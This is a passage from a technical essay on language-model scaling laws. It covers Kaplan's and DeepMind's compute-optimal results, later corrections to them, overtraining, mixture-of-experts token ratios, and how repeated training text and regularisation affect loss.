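Loss starts to fall more slowly at the crossing, a trillion parameters. The crossing point changes if the developer adds text or trains differently, and nobody located it by testing what models could do, so it doesn't show that models become much more useful at that size.

According to one argument, usefulness could still rise quickly near such a ceiling. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding random tokens to the text, which would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making any model worse at language. They suggested that what matters is the distance from the lowest possible loss. If the lowest possible loss were 1.70, a fall from 1.80 to 1.75 would halve that distance and might mean a big improvement in quality.

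Henighan and colleagues found some evidence for this in images. They trained models to predict the pixels of small pictures, then fine-tuned them to classify the pictures. Above about 10 million parameters, the models' loss on pixels was close to the irreducible loss and had begun to level off. But their classification errors kept falling with size along a smooth power law, with no jump at any size. So larger models can keep becoming more useful even after the loss curve levels off.

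Because of the collision, nostalgebraist doubted in *the scaling inconsistency* that scaling on text alone would be productive much past GPT-3. He argued that a larger model is better at learning from its data but can't learn more than the data contains, and he judged that the full-size GPT-3 had already reached the stage where only more data would help. The web collection Common Crawl, with 410 billion tokens after OpenAI's filtering, seemed to him close to all the text there was. In the comments, Gwern replied that large specialised sources such as GitHub could teach a model far more than their subject suggests. Nostalgebraist was right that developers would need more text, but there was at least 36 times as much as he had thought, since they have now trained on 15 trillion tokens.

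Finnveden used the collision to choose between the laws in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He trusted the joint formula for $L(N,D)$ beyond the crossing and assumed that models with more than about a trillion parameters would train for a single pass, at a cost of 6ND operations. He then looked for the split between parameters and text that reaches a given loss most cheaply. With the constants above, the answer is about

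$$D \approx 1{,}600 \times N^{0.74},$$

less than a third of what the overfitting rule requires. For 175 billion parameters this comes to 313 billion tokens, almost exactly what GPT-3 had. The penalty under this split is 5.9 per cent at every size. If the formula is right, then, a developer who wants the best model for the money should accept some overfitting, because getting rid of it costs more than it gains. At GPT-3's size, doubling the text would have lowered the loss by 2.5 per cent and doubling the parameters by 2.6.

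Finnveden treated the results as approximate. GPT-3 had used about six times as much computation as the formula gave for its loss, and he thought his forecasts were unlikely to be too low by more than that factor. Using the study's other set of constants raised his estimates of computation by a factor of two to five. He also thought developers could find at least ten times as much text as the roughly one trillion tokens he counted in Common Crawl. That guess turned out to be better than nostalgebraist's.

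### How far the result reaches

The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, and the formula gives it a penalty of just under 3 per cent on the full collection. The figures for GPT-3 extrapolate the formula to a model more than 100 times larger, and those for 1.75 trillion parameters to one more than 1,000 times larger. The formula also has no term for irreducible loss, so it must become too optimistic at some point.

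The study's formula for test loss fitted poorly on the smallest portion of text, where one pass took only 40 updates and overfitting set in very early. Kaplan and colleagues thought such a small dataset might follow different rules. They also saw test loss rise for a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, which was unusual in having only 12 layers. It got worse at predicting a collection of internet books as it trained on web pages. They called this surprising and saw it in no other experiment.

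The study's training method may have exaggerated the harm from scarce text. Its standard schedule made large changes to the parameters at first and smaller ones towards the end, which usually improves the final result. Runs on small datasets stopped early, perhaps before the smaller changes had begun. If so, the true penalties for small datasets are lower than the formula gives.

The 2020 study's biggest gap is that it did not tune regularisation. Kaplan and colleagues warned that better methods could change their results "quantitatively or qualitatively". A large model with little text presumably needs stronger regularisation than a small model with plenty. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tuned regularisation for each model size, along with the number of passes through the text and the size of the updates. The best settings used much stronger weight decay than usual, and with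 them the loss kept falling smoothly as models grew, even though the amount of training text was fixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that the strength of regularisation also changes how much repeated text a model can tolerate. The penalties measured in 2020 therefore reflect how the models were trained as well as the shortage of text.

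## How much data should a model of a given size have?

The 2020 study advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models and little on more text. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this advice had led developers to train the largest models on far too little text. They looked for the combination of parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation.

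With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text. A model that is too small can't learn much from its text, and one that is too large uses up the compute before it has trained on enough. The compute-optimal size is in between.

### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best way to split a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data.

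One was to train each model size for four different lengths of time and look up, for 1,500 amounts of computation, which run had the lowest loss. Another was to fix nine amounts of computation and train models of many sizes with each. For any one amount, the losses form a valley when plotted against model size, and the researchers took the bottom of a fitted parabola as the best size. Finally, they fitted all the final losses with the formula that Finzi and colleagues later took as their starting point:

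$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

After the irreducible loss E, the second term comes from limited size and the third from limited text. Minimising the formula with 6ND fixed at C gives

$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)},$$

so if α and β are about equal, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
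|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss among training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Valleys at fixed computation | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With exponents of 0.5, ten times as much computation should go into a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text. The number of tokens per parameter then stays constant, and it came out at about 20. By the training-curve estimate, a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20 billion tokens, one with 175 billion on 3.7 trillion, and one with a trillion on 21 trillion.

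For a model of GPT-3's size, DeepMind's figure is almost four times as much text as the 2020 rule required to keep overfitting below 2 per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted more text to lower the loss rather than to limit overfitting. In models like GPT-3, using extra computation to train on more text lowered the loss more than using it to add parameters.

### The test against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best size for a model trained with as much computation as Gopher was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They therefore used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

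Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of The Pile, a varied collection of test texts. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, compared with 60.0 for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the 57 topics. On 62 BIG-Bench tasks it averaged 65.1 per cent, compared with 54.4 for Gopher. It also takes about a quarter as much computation to run.

The comparison was imperfect, partly because DeepMind had improved the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The new version clearly outperformed the one used for Gopher in a test with 680-million-parameter models. Chinchilla was also more likely to have seen some of the test passages, because it had four times as much training text. A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. Hoffmann and colleagues used $10^{21}$ operations to train each of two models, one with 2.8 billion parameters, the best size by their own estimate, and one with 4.7 billion,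 the best size by Kaplan's. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

### Why the 2020 advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it over the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model, so a run judged after far fewer tokens had a higher loss than it would have had with a schedule of that shorter length.

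Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected the method step by step. These are their results on a large collection of web pages:

| Method | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 |
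| Also counting the last layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate, with training settings tuned for each model size | 0.50 |

The last layer of a model turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understates the computation by about 10 per cent in the larger models and about 90 per cent in the smallest. Training begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate gradually rises. In 2020 the warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, longer than the whole ideal training run for some small ones. Those models had to train for longer than was efficient to finish the warm-up. As a result, runs with little computation seemed to need a lot of text, so the need for text seemed to grow only slowly with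 computation. The final correction was mainly to batch size, the amount of text per update. The old batches were so large that small models got only a few hundred updates.

Hoffmann's own explanation, the learning-rate schedule, moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the last row reaches 0.50 without it. (The series starts above Kaplan's published 0.73 because that figure already included a rough correction for batch size. Without it, the 2020 exponent was 0.88.)

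Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues leaving the parameters for the vocabulary and word positions out of their count. By Pearce and Song's formula, these make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, but less than 5 per cent in one with a billion. When they recalculated DeepMind's law using Kaplan's way of counting and range of model sizes, the exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78.

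The counting may explain less of the error than that. In Porian's runs, the closely related correction for the last layer accounts for less than half of the change. But both papers trace the error to the smallest models, where a distortion changed the slope of the line that developers then extended to models over 100 times larger than any Kaplan's group had trained.

### How firm is the figure of 20?

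In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of DeepMind's training runs from a graph in its paper, reading each loss from the colour of its point, and found that DeepMind's published formula fitted them badly. DeepMind had rounded the constants, and its fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the lead researchers later confirmed. For a budget like Chinchilla's, the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two estimates, while the refitted formula gives about 20.

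| Constants | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Published, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Refitted | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15 per cent from those implied by its descriptions of the models. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters was still near 20 whichever counts they used.

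The best ratio of tokens to parameters need not be 20 for other text or other training methods. In *Skaling*, the best ratio falls as computation grows in one set of training runs and rises in another. Extrapolating the first set to $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations gives about 380 tokens per parameter with DeepMind's type of formula, but 20 to 40 with estimates made directly from the slopes of the loss. Some of this variation should come from the text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast loss falls with more data by using two measurements of the text. These are how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance and how much each additional token of context helps in predicting the next one. The predictions matched the results of small models trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles.

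A moderate error in the number of tokens wastes little computation, because the loss hardly changes near the bottom of the valley. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that fitting parabolas to the valleys gives biased answers, because the valleys are not really parabolas and researchers do not always centre their experiments on the lowest point. In Meta's experiments for Llama 3, the method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 per cent. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, that error would waste only 6.5 per cent of the computation.

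### Too large for the budget, but not overfitted

Hoffmann and colleagues called the large models of the time "considerably over-sized, given their respective compute budgets". That can sound like confirmation of the overfitting objection, but it is a separate complaint. With the refitted constants, Gopher's predicted loss is

$$1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.000 \text{ nats (after rounding)},$$

where 0.050 comes from its limited size and 0.132 from its limited text. Doubling its parameters would lower the loss to 1.989. Doubling its text would cost the same amount of computation and lower the loss to 1.970. Gopher was too large for its budget because DeepMind could have spent the computation better. Its extra parameters were still helping it predict new text.

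The study did not look for overfitting in the ordinary sense. It used training loss in place of test loss, on the grounds that no run was long enough to use up the whole collection of text, although Chinchilla did go through its main web collection 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. The study's formula, like the one from 2020, also can't describe a loss that rises with model size.

The refitted formula gives an overfitting penalty of 7.1 per cent for Gopher and 4.0 per cent for Chinchilla. As with the 2020 formula, even a nearly ideal split leaves some penalty.

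### What size reaches a given loss?

Suppose an ability appears once the loss falls to some value η, as Du and colleagues found for exam questions. Solving the formula for N gives the size at which that happens:

$$N = \left(\frac{A}{\eta - E - B/D^{\beta}}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The size a model needs to reach a loss of η depends on how much text it is trained on. Suppose η is Chinchilla's predicted loss, which is 1.974 nats with the refitted constants. A model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens then needs 70 billion parameters, because those are Chinchilla's own figures. It would need 2.2 trillion parameters with 300 billion tokens, and at least 11 billion even with unlimited text. The same threshold in loss can therefore appear as a threshold in size almost anywhere across a 200-fold range.

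The last of these figures also depends heavily on the constants. The "floor" below is the lowest loss that a model of unlimited size could reach on 300 billion tokens.

| Constants | Predicted loss of Chinchilla | Floor with 300 billion tokens | Parameters needed to match Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.937 | 1.941 | no size is enough |
| Published, before rounding | 1.921 | 1.914 | 120 trillion |
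| Refitted | 1.974 | 1.949 | 2.2 trillion |

Rounding in the published constants makes the formula imply that no model trained on as little text as GPT-3 or Gopher could match Chinchilla, however large it was. With the unrounded constants, the formula implies no such limit.

The result is sensitive to the choice of constants because it depends on the difference between two similar numbers. The irreducible loss cancels out, since both models have it. With any of the three sets of constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.08 nats higher with 70 billion parameters than it would be with an unlimited number. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion lowers its loss by 0.088, 0.078 or 0.057 nats, depending on the set. If the second number exceeds the first, a model trained on 300 billion tokens can't match Chinchilla at any size. If it falls slightly short, the required size is finite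 but enormous, because halving the difference multiplies N by more than seven.

The refitted figure of 2.2 trillion is doubtful too. It describes a model over 130 times larger than any in the data, with 0.14 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were far higher than the formula could explain. The true requirement could well be larger. *Skaling* also finds that this type of formula is least accurate when model size and amount of text are most out of balance.

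Better fitting methods would not remove the uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs, including the one recovered from DeepMind's graph. They looked for formulas that fitted the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned. When these formulas were extrapolated to 300 times the computation used by the largest run, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. A forecast that gives a single parameter count for reaching a given loss is therefore far more precise than such data can support.

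Under all three sets of constants, making up for less text with a larger model takes far more parameters and computation. Even under the set most favourable to larger models, matching Chinchilla with 300 billion tokens would take over 30 times as many parameters and nearly seven times as much training computation.

### Training far past 20

The compute-optimal ratio minimises the cost of training and ignores the cost of use, which is about 2N operations per token.

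According to the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30 per cent more computation than training Chinchilla. In use, it would save 70 billion operations per token, which would make up for the extra training computation after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A popular service can process that many quickly, so its developer should deliberately train past the compute-optimal ratio. Researchers call this overtraining, which is unrelated to overfitting.

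In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested whether scaling laws still hold for such models. They trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used small runs to accurately predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, about 640 per parameter. The small runs took 300 times less computation than training that model.

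Meta went further with Llama 3 in 2024, training the 8-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times the compute-optimal ratio. It reported that the model was still improving. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.02 nats for a model with that size and amount of training, compared with 2.01 for one with GPT-3's parameters and tokens. Those figures assume DeepMind's text and apply the formula well beyond the range of its data, but they suggest that enough text can make up for a 22-fold difference in size. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, was trained on only about 39 tokens per parameter. Czech and colleagues note that developers still often train their largest models near the compute-optimal point and deliberately overtrain the small and medium ones.

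Very long pretraining may make a model worse after fine-tuning, even if its loss keeps improving. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. After further training to follow instructions, the version that had seen 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 per cent worse on several benchmarks than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion, although its loss had been better before that step. The researchers think that long pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive, so later changes damage more of what it has learned. Nearly all models that people use go through such tuning. But the drop was small and came at over 2,000 tokens per parameter, a ratio that developers have since far exceeded with small models.

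### When a model uses only some of its parameters

Many recent models have two values for tokens per parameter, one based on all their parameters and one based only on their active parameters, which are the ones used on any one token. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and only a few experts are used for each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active.

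The developers of these open models have disclosed their sizes and pretraining tokens:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 0.6 billion | all | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 2025 | 3 billion | all | 11 trillion | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 2025 | 27 billion | all | 14 trillion | 520 | 520 |
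| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 150 | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 480 |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,300 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 710 |

Kimi K2 was trained on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter if one counts all its parameters, but on 24 times the 20-token figure if one counts only the active ones. The figure doesn't quite fit either count, because DeepMind derived it from models that use every parameter on every token. The active count is the relevant one for estimating the computation needed to train and run the model, since only the active parameters are used to process a given token.

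For overfitting, the total parameter count matters more, because any of the parameters can store training text. Even by that count, Kimi K2 is much further from memorising its text than GPT-3 was. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could store more than four fifths of the unpredictable information in its text, while Kimi K2 could store about a tenth if its text is as hard to predict as GPT-3's.

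## What happens when the text runs out and must be repeated?

Large models avoid serious overfitting largely because they go through most of their training text only once, which requires a steady supply of new text. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the amount of text on the web grows about 3% a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining quadruples. If they split the extra computation evenly between parameters and tokens, as DeepMind's study recommends, they need twice as many tokens each year. A developer who now uses a tenth of the suitable text would need all of it in about three and a half years. Two years later, the same plan would take four passes through the text, and two years after that, sixteen.

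When developers run out of text depends on which text counts as usable. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) defines the stock as all the public text that people have written. It estimated that developers would use up high-quality English text by 2024, according to Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. Developers have kept finding more text. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, though that total includes other languages and computer code. Many languages are already short of text. Muennighoff and colleagues put the filtered web text available in Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian at roughly 100 million tokens each, which by DeepMind's ratio is enough for a model with about 5 million parameters.

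### Repeating a small part of the text

Developers repeat some text by accident, because the same passages appear on many web pages, and some deliberately, because they want more of their best sources. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested how much harm this does by training models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main series, 90 per cent of the tokens were new and 10 per cent came from repeating a much smaller sample.

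In one experiment, a sample of 100 million tokens was repeated 100 times, making up a tenth of the training tokens. The resulting model had 800 million parameters but predicted new text little better than a normal model with 340 million. Repeating a larger sample a few times, or a tiny sample a great many times, did little harm. The damage peaked at about the point where the model could predict the repeated text almost perfectly, which is the double-descent pattern again.

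Fewer repeats were enough to harm larger models. With about 120 repeats, models below 100 million parameters followed the usual scaling law, while larger ones did worse than it predicted. Extending this trend, Hernandez and colleagues predicted that only two repeats would significantly harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. That supports the overfitting objection fairly directly, since GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over. But Hernandez and colleagues assumed that every model trains on 100 billion tokens, and they expected less damage in practice because training beyond the point of greatest harm helped.

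They suspected that memorising the sample used up a large part of the model's capacity. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because Morris and colleagues estimate that a model can store 3.6 bits per parameter. If each repeated token held about four bits that the model could not predict, memorising the whole sample would use about a seventh of an 800-million-parameter model's capacity.

Damage to particular skills may explain more of the harm from repetition. The researchers tested their models on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book repeated eleven times, which any model that can copy can easily predict. When 3 per cent of the training tokens were repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied only as well as normal models a third of their size. On ordinary text, their loss matched that of normal models only about 15 per cent smaller. The attention patterns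 that copying depends on had also deteriorated.

### Repeating all of it

Muennighoff and colleagues studied what would happen in a real shortage, when developers would repeat the entire collection. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on portions of C4, a collection of web text. The longest runs made 1,500 passes through their data. Unlike Kaplan and colleagues, they did not stop training early, because they wanted to observe overfitting.

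"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" is best known for the result that training on the same text about four times is almost as good as training on new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than that of a same-sized model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Performance on 19 language tasks also did not differ significantly up to about four passes.

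To describe what happens after that, they replaced the dataset size in DeepMind's formula with a smaller "effective" number of tokens. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats (passes minus one), it is

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right],$$

where the fitted constant R* is about 15.4. The first repeats are worth nearly as much as new text, and later ones are worth less and less:

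| Passes | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 40 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent amount of new text (multiples of U) | 1 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 16.4 |

They applied the same formula to parameters, with a constant of 5.3 in place of 15.4. Once a model exceeds the compute-optimal size for its unique text, each extra parameter adds less than the one before, and no matter how large the model is, it can be worth at most 6.3 times the compute-optimal size. For GPT-3's 238 billion unique tokens, that size is about 12 billion parameters. By this formula, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters were worth about 71 billion, and no model trained on that text could be worth more than about 76 billion.

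The loss sometimes rose in the experiments, although under the formula it can only level off. With 100 million tokens, the best results came from models with 20 to 60 times as many parameters as the compute-optimal size, trained for 20 to 60 passes. Beyond that, more parameters or more passes raised the loss. Models with over 2 billion parameters did worse than models with 200 million to 1 billion even after a single pass. A model has little chance to memorise anything in a single pass, so poorly chosen training settings are a more likely cause than classical overfitting.

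Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most runs of this kind from their fit. They reasoned that a developer can always stop sooner or use a smaller model, and guessed that better regularisation would prevent the rise. They did not test that guess directly. They tried a different method of choosing learning rates for large models, but it raised the loss.

Their data are also noisier than the smooth formula suggests. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that 214 of the 232 combinations of model size, text and training length have only one run. In three of the other 18, the losses of supposedly identical runs differ by 0.17 to 0.36 nats. The finding about four passes is better supported than the exact constants, because it appears both in the loss and on the language tasks.

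### Regularisation tuned for each size

*Pre-training under infinite compute* tested the guess about regularisation. The researchers limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computation. With the usual settings, too many passes over the text made a 300-million-parameter model worse. Even when they chose the best number of passes and learning rate for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters predicted new text less well than one with 600 million, so the overfitting objection was right here in its strong form.

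The usual settings include a weight decay of 0.1, a figure that many developers took from GPT-3. The researchers then tuned it for each size, together with the learning rate and the number of passes:

| Parameters | Weight decay | Learning rate | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |

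In the last row, each update at the full learning rate shrinks every parameter by 0.32 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent under a weight decay of 0.1. With these settings, the loss fell at every step up in size and closely followed

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

with N in billions of parameters. The largest model had seven parameters per unique token, roughly ten times GPT-3's ratio, and was still better than the smaller ones. This is the clearest evidence that the earlier rise in loss came from the training method and not from size itself. But the formula also shows how little size has left to offer. Going from 1.4 billion parameters to an unlimited number would lower the loss by less than 0.04 nats.

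Combining several models worked better than enlarging one. The researchers trained models on the same text from different random starting points, then averaged the scores from which each model calculates its probabilities. Three 300-million-parameter models together beat the projected limit for a single model of any size. One suggested reason is that each model learns only some of the useful patterns, and different models learn different ones.

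| Method, with 200 million tokens | Best loss |
|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 |
| Tuned regularisation, unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

The last three figures are extrapolations. The researchers estimate that a developer with the usual settings would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last figure. The best combination they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75. The reduction was similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the most they tried when training from scratch.

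Models in a large group should make more passes over the text, with less weight decay, than a model used alone, because averaging cancels some of their individual overfitting. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) has since used a simplified mathematical model of training to derive stopping times that depend on how many models are combined.

In a more practical experiment, the researchers trained eight copies of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, making repeated passes through 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 per cent. Stronger weight decay did not help here, so the settings in the table do not suit every case.

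### What each repeat costs

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* offers a formula in which repetition can do harm. The researchers trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. They kept DeepMind's formula, counted repeated tokens as if they were new, and added a term for overfitting. Its simplest version is

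$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left[U(1+R)\right]^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

Each repeat therefore makes the third term smaller, because the model learns more from the text, and the last term larger. The harm grows with the number of parameters per unique token. The fitted value of P was 0.023 with a weight decay of 0.1 and 0.007 with a weight decay of 1.0, a reduction of about 70 per cent.

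Take a model with 500 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens. With a weight decay of 0.1, the irreducible loss is 1.84 nats and the term for limited size adds 0.53. The rest depends on the number of passes:

| Passes | Loss from limited text | Loss from overfitting | Total loss | Total with weight decay of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.78 | 3.76 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.06 | 3.47 | 3.44 |
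| 4 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 3.32 | 3.24 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 3.35 | 3.15 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 3.67 | 3.17 |

The best number of passes is five with ordinary weight decay and ten with strong weight decay. A more accurate version of the formula, with four fitted constants for overfitting, also gives five passes for ordinary weight decay, but the loss rises more steeply after that.

The overfitting term has the same form as the classical rule of thumb, k/(2n). The classical rule multiplies the ratio of parameters to data by 0.5, while this formula multiplies it by 0.023 for every repeat, so it would take about 22 repeats to do as much harm as the classical rule predicts. For GPT-3, where repeats made up only about a fifth of the training tokens, the term comes to 0.004 nats, compared with 0.29 by the classical rule. (That applies the formula to a model far larger than any in the study, and spreads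 the repeats evenly, which OpenAI did not do.)

As in the classical rule, a model can be too large for its text. With 200 million unique tokens and four passes, the formula gives a best size of about 470 million parameters, or 1.3 billion with strong weight decay. A developer can avoid this problem with a larger model by making fewer passes. The researchers tested this with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation. DeepMind's formula, which treats repeated text as new, gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, and the resulting model had a loss of 3.02 nats. The new formula gave three passes and 2.2 billion parameters, more than four per unique token, and the resulting model had a better loss of 2.88 nats.

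Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, a smaller model with more passes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws* attributes the disagreement to their constants for new text, which they had taken from DeepMind's runs and which fitted their own single-pass runs poorly. When the later researchers refitted those constants to Muennighoff's runs, the limit on useful parameters practically disappeared, with its constant rising from 5.3 to 3,294. The claim that GPT-3's parameters were worth only 71 billion therefore has little support. Text still loses value with repetition after the refit.

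Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 3.0 made P 29 times smaller but raised the fitted floor on the loss from 1.84 to 2.79 nats, so this increase helps only when text is very scarce and computation is plentiful. The formula cannot represent double descent.

### Making old text look new

Repeating text does less harm if the model sees it arranged differently on each pass. Training programs usually join documents together and cut the result into sequences of fixed length. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) shuffled the documents before each pass, then joined and cut them again, so that the same document appeared next to different neighbours. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on one billion unique tokens, this lowered the best loss from 3.12 to 3.06 nats when each update used 512 sequences.

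Using 64 sequences per update instead of 512, without the recutting, helped more and lowered the loss from 3.12 to 2.98. Each update depends on a smaller sample of text and is more random, which probably makes it harder for the model to fit accidental details. With still smaller samples, the model overfitted again. Combining fewer sequences per update, recutting, and weight decay on the parameters that encode the vocabulary lowered the loss to 2.95 and raised the best number of passes from 8 to 32. For a model with 153 million parameters, the best number rose from 40 to 240. So a result such as "returns end after 16 passes" applies to one model and training method, and is weak evidence about the text itself.

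Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, altered the exercise itself. Their model had 150 million parameters and only 75 million tokens of text. With ordinary training, its loss reached a minimum of 4.015 nats after 16 passes and then rose. They tried several changes:

- Replacing 15 per cent of the input tokens with random ones, while still asking for the original next token, lowered the minimum to 3.841.
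- Having the model predict half of the sequences backwards lowered it to 3.910.
- Sometimes asking for a token up to five places ahead lowered it to 3.870.
- Combining all three, with only 5 per cent random tokens, lowered it to 3.805 and moved the minimum to pass 68.

Some methods interfered with each other when combined. Heavy random replacement removed information that the model needed to predict further ahead, so using the two together was hardly better than ordinary training. The best combination raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.0 to 42.9 per cent, but scores for such a small model are noisy. Chen and colleagues also used a weight decay of only 0.033, while *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that 0.8 was best for a model of the same size. Much of their gain might therefore disappear with properly tuned weight decay.

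The idea comes from text diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden or corrupted tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Training hides different tokens on each pass, so the same sentence provides many different prediction tasks. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models make better use of repeated text and overtake next-token models given enough computation.

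*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) disputes the explanation and attributes diffusion's advantage mainly to randomly removing tokens. It finds that next-token models can do as well or better when they train with dropout and weight decay. The results of Chen and colleagues fit this finding, since corrupting the input also helped an ordinary next-token model. Diffusion's advantage over a poorly regularised model is therefore a weak reason to switch to diffusion, particularly as diffusion models need many steps to write good text.

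### Adding tokens from code and from models

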